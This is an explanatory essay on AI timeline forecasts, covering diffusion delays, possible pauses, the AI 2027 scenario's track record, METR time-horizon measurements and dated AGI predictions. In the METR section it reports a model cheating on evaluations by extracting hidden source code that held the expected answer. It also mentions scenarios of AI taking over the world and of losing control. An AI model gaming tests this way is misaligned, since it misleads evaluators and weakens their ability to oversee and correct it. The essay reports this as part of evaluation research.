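Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases and old computer systems to the list, and considers whether AI could go around such obstacles. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies did something like this when they invented far cheaper ways to make medicines instead of copying the Western process. They still needed years of trials and negotiations with regulators before they changed the industry.

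These delays vary so much between jobs that a single figure for the whole economy can be misleading. AGI could probably take over unlicensed office work within a few years, while medicine, law and government might take decades. As Binder points out, an industrial explosion could happen before AI replaces doctors or lawyers, although factories and mines need permits too.

Binder also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a ten-year delay would make a prediction of one within a few years of AGI wrong.

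### Choosing to go slowly

So far, the delays have been side effects of laws and habits that mostly existed before AI. Governments and companies can also slow AI on purpose. In 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, because of the model's hacking abilities. The pause in data-centre approvals in Texas affects an earlier stage, the building of computing capacity.

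Public opposition could lead to much longer delays. Interconnects' *When will average people feel AIs* warns that a backlash could hold back AI as it did American nuclear power. The benefits of AI are still too indirect for most people to notice, and many already resent the large technology companies. The essay places the industry in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion and suggests that the public is unlikely to be patient for that long.

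Narayanan wants some limits to be deliberate. He thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI had good values, and that governments should prevent it. He also warned the researchers in Seoul that the political backlash would grow if they let AI take over their own work without setting boundaries.

The effects of a restriction depend on whether it applies to training or deployment. If developers stopped training new models, AI research done by AI would slow down, but firms would continue to adopt existing models. Narayanan believes existing AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades without any further improvement. A restriction on deployment, such as a law that stopped AI from practising medicine, would protect doctors' jobs but would not slow an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

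### Whether restraint would last

Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and so potentially four times the weapons. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from buying or developing the same machines. Because the temptation would never go away, Binder concludes that someone would eventually give in.

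Competition has not always had this effect. Nuclear power stagnated for decades in the United States while other countries kept building reactors. But giving up nuclear power meant losing only a modest advantage, whereas a country that gave up annual doubling would quickly fall far behind. The pressure Binder describes would therefore be much stronger, at least once one country had shown that annual doubling was possible.

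An agreement would be easier to enforce before that point. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but advanced AI currently depends on chips that very few companies can make. Governments that wanted to limit large training runs would have only a few suppliers to watch. This advantage would shrink as algorithms improved and more countries learned to make good chips.

Alexander thinks that if the US government wanted to pause AI and opened talks with China, there would be a 15% chance of a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. Chinese leaders have said that they worry about AI, especially about unemployment, and a pause would help China because it is behind. But China specialists in Washington regard the Chinese government as a very difficult negotiating partner, and Alexander expects the Trump administration to handle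 the talks badly.

His 15% applies only if the United States wants a pause, which he considers out of character for the current administration, so the overall chance is lower. But he counts only an agreement that would satisfy most safety researchers. Two governments could agree on something weaker, such as a limit on the size of training runs or mandatory inspections of data centres, and that might still slow AI by several years.

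An agreement also doesn't have to be permanent to affect the forecasts. If one held for ten years and then collapsed, Binder would be right that restraint doesn't last, but an industrial explosion expected in the early 2030s would not begin until the 2040s.

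## How the forecasts of both sides have fared

People on both sides have made predictions about the last two years that can already be checked, unlike their forecasts for the 2030s. Most of these predictions are about what AI can do and how much it earns, so the results are better evidence of how fast AI improves than of how fast it could change the physical world.

### What the two sides agreed on in 2025

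In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his AI 2027 co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. They defined *strong AGI* as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

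| What both sides expected | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match the best experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Happening early |
| AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Doubtful, at least in mathematics |
| Automating part of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically | In dispute |
| Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their minds |
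| AI might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Open |

The prediction about science now looks too cautious, given the mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026. People still chose the problems, though, so whether AI worked "independently" is debatable.

The two groups disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. Kokotajlo's group thought AI's unreliability on everyday tasks would probably disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI started improving itself. Evidence of self-improvement could therefore count against their view before AI changes the wider economy.

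### Benchmarks that fell early

The joint essay named ARC-AGI-3 as a test that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. The test consists of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. With software that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its notes and history, it scored 99.9%. Whether AI has mastered the test depends on which result one accepts, but even the lower score is a gain of about 62 percentage points in six months.

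Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was similar. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. But the gain is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

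The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to distrust the panel's slower predictions about capabilities, but it doesn't show how many years off the panel's date for AGI is.

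Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Respondents to a 2025 survey predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 88% by the end of that year. The actual figure was 81%.

New tests keep replacing the old ones. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. The best model scores 12% on it. Toby Ord points out that nobody knows how many more such tests AI would have to master before it counted as AGI. But a low score on a new test is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, since the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

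### The AI 2027 scenario and its pace

In AI 2027, published in April 2025, AI companies automate programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. China steals a leading American model, intensifying the race between the two countries, and AI takes over the world by 2030. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects daily life to change little before superintelligence arrives, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research before other professions. By his account, AI's small effects on employment and productivity so far are not evidence against the scenario.

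Superintelligent AI then organises a robot economy. Companies convert car factories to make robots and at first hire large numbers of unskilled people, whom AI coaches through their phones. The scenario allows about a year for this. Kokotajlo's group looked at how quickly the American economy switched to making weapons in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligence could manage such a switch five times as fast. They reasoned that industrialists like Elon Musk already build factories much faster than other capable managers, so people don't seem to be near the limit of how fast it can be done.

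This is a reasonable argument that better management would help. But a converted factory also needs new machine tools, and differences between managers don't show how quickly suppliers could deliver them.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with events. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that something the scenario expected to take a year would take about a year and a half. By July, preliminary figures suggested 75%. Some of the individual results were:

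| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI also sped up programmers at AI companies less than the scenario predicted, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated the speedup at the start. Their predictions about AI products were more accurate. They expected companies to advertise agents as personal assistants that could order food, but thought these assistants would struggle to find many users while coding agents became valuable.

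The forecasters assessed their own work and arrived at the 65% by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. An error in one of their original graphs also affects the assessment. The length of programming task that AI could handle had grown at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model had actually implied.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

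AI 2027 depicted strong AGI arriving earlier than its own writers' median forecasts. When it appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint essay, seven months later, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Sceptics could fairly have said then that AGI was getting no closer.

In 2026 the dates moved back. Kokotajlo has given them for several different milestones:

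| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

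*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes two changes in assumptions that explain much of the April revision. Kokotajlo had thought the length of task that AI can do was doubling every 5.5 months, and he shortened this to four months. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

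These assumptions strongly affect the forecast dates. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks at the required success rate. Reaching tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires 11 doublings, which take five years at 5.5 months each but three years and eight months at four months each. Reducing the target from three working years to one brings the date forward by about another six months. The shorter doubling time came from new measurements, but the lower target was largely a judgement about how good one model seemed.

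Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they can't say what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite length would be enough. Since August they have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The task lengths in these forecasts come from METR, which has published the most widely used measure of AI's progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. Skilled people first do more than 100 software tasks, so that researchers know how long each one takes. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Researchers fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time a person needed. We can write such a curve as

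p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*.

A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it can't do everything a person could do in that time. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter, a quarter as long if b is 1.

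| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. On those figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced some of the recent values by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. Later estimates by others put the recent doubling time at about four months. Over a year, doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by less than four, doubling every four months by eight, and doubling every 89 days by 17.

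The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of their compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and that they can't keep doing so once that share is large.

METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because its test has too few tasks that long. When a model passes nearly every task, researchers have few failures for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Models with horizons of 20 and 100 hours could then get almost the same results, and one faulty task could shift the estimate by many hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

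Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on whether researchers counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, successes or neither.

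On 20 November, METR released new measurements that add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so the predicted slowdown hasn't clearly begun. But models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

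Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this difference, and Kapoor said it didn't surprise him. We can't tell from it how long the difference will last. AI might improve at research judgement once developers find a way to train that skill, as it did at mathematics.

### The November 2026 revisions

The largest recent change in forecasts followed a report by four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Judging by test scores, they estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

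In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI (about 2^0.8), five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

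Several simple extrapolations were used to check the forecast, and most put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations are less independent than they look, because most extend trends from the same short period at the same few companies.

When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly revised their model, but the measurement is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

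The result would be much less surprising at the low end of METR's range. If progress had accelerated only 1.3-fold and AI had caused 80% of that, AI alone would have sped up progress about 1.2-fold. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year.

Anthropic's faster progress has other explanations too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of it came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

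Other people who take a fast transformation seriously are more cautious than Lifland's group. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He considers it a realistic possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the default.

### Shorter tasks in real research

Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, compares these forecasts with how AI performs at work. OpenAI and Google have published how often agents used by their own staff succeed at tasks of different lengths. From these figures, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks put the task length 33 and 41 times as high, and the original AI 2027 forecast put it more than 100 times as high.

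Part of this gap comes from how people timed the tasks. METR's times are for skilled programmers, but a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks also come with unclear instructions and faulty tools, which benchmark designers try to remove from their tests.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, still much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a model from the spring. OpenAI's staff still play a central part in the research.

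Doubling every four months would close even a 100-fold gap in a little over two years, so Naam's more important claim is about the growth rate. He finds that from June to October, the 80% horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, dates based on benchmarks will be wrong by many years. But his data cover only four months at one company, and researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

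### A sceptical forecast from ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached one of the lowest estimates by a different route. They wrote it for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Their definition is strict, since AI has to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, including physical work. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

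| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
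| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4%. Forecasters who use this method have to state each assumption, which guards against the common mistake of judging a detailed story likely because each part sounds plausible. If ten steps each had a 79% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 10% of the time.

Multiplying the chances of individual steps can also give a figure that is far too low. Suppose an outcome requires ten steps, and each depends on how useful AI turns out to be in engineering. There is a 50% chance that AI is very useful, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying ten of those chances gives 0.1%. The correct answer is about 17%, which is half of the 35% chance that all ten steps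 succeed if AI is very useful (0.9¹⁰).

Multiplying the probabilities would still work if the forecaster updated properly at every step. After the first success, the chance of the second should rise from 50% to 82%, and the chances of later ones should approach 90%. People rarely adjust that much, because they would have to imagine a world quite different from the one they expect.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say they adjusted their estimates. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also made war and regulation more likely in such a world, which lowers their final estimate. But they doubted that AI would greatly speed up improvements in chips, and someone who expects AI to take over research would raise several of their numbers at once.

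The cost of running AI matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. If cost were no obstacle, their overall probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. A much higher estimate would also require rejecting their doubts about learning, robots and production. Even if every technical step were certain, the five possible derailments would limit the probability to 38%.

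### The dates people give now

Some of the most prominent recent warnings contain no date for AGI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". In November he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or someone could overthrow the government. "Reasonable chance" could mean many different probabilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about such extreme risks still think the danger is more likely a few years away than a few months.

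The next table compares forecasts that do give dates. It includes Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI that could at least double the pace of science | Median of 2038 |
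| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

These forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different things. A superhuman AI researcher only has to replace people at AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance, so their forecast implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

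Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues think AI could go from replacing AI researchers to doing all white-collar work within months, so they would expect the institute's version of AGI many years before 2050, too. All the other forecasts in the table date from before METR's report on Anthropic, and some may have changed since.

A single date can also hide how unsure the forecaster is. Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a century, and he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Someone with his views would prepare both for it to arrive in 2027 and for it to arrive in 2050.

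Few forecasts extend beyond AGI to what people would build with it. One exception is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), to which 46 forecasters gave a combined probability of 0.3% in November 2025. Christiano's 2023 estimates were far higher, but they were for whether AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, not whether anyone would be building one.

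The 46 forecasters are a small group, and they answered before AI's rapid progress in 2026. Answers to a related question suggest that they expect faster change than usual. The median forecast from 28 Metaculus forecasters was that humanity would consume 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy per year five years after AGI, about 2.4 times today's consumption. That would be very fast growth if AGI arrived soon, but it is little more than one of the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's full output.
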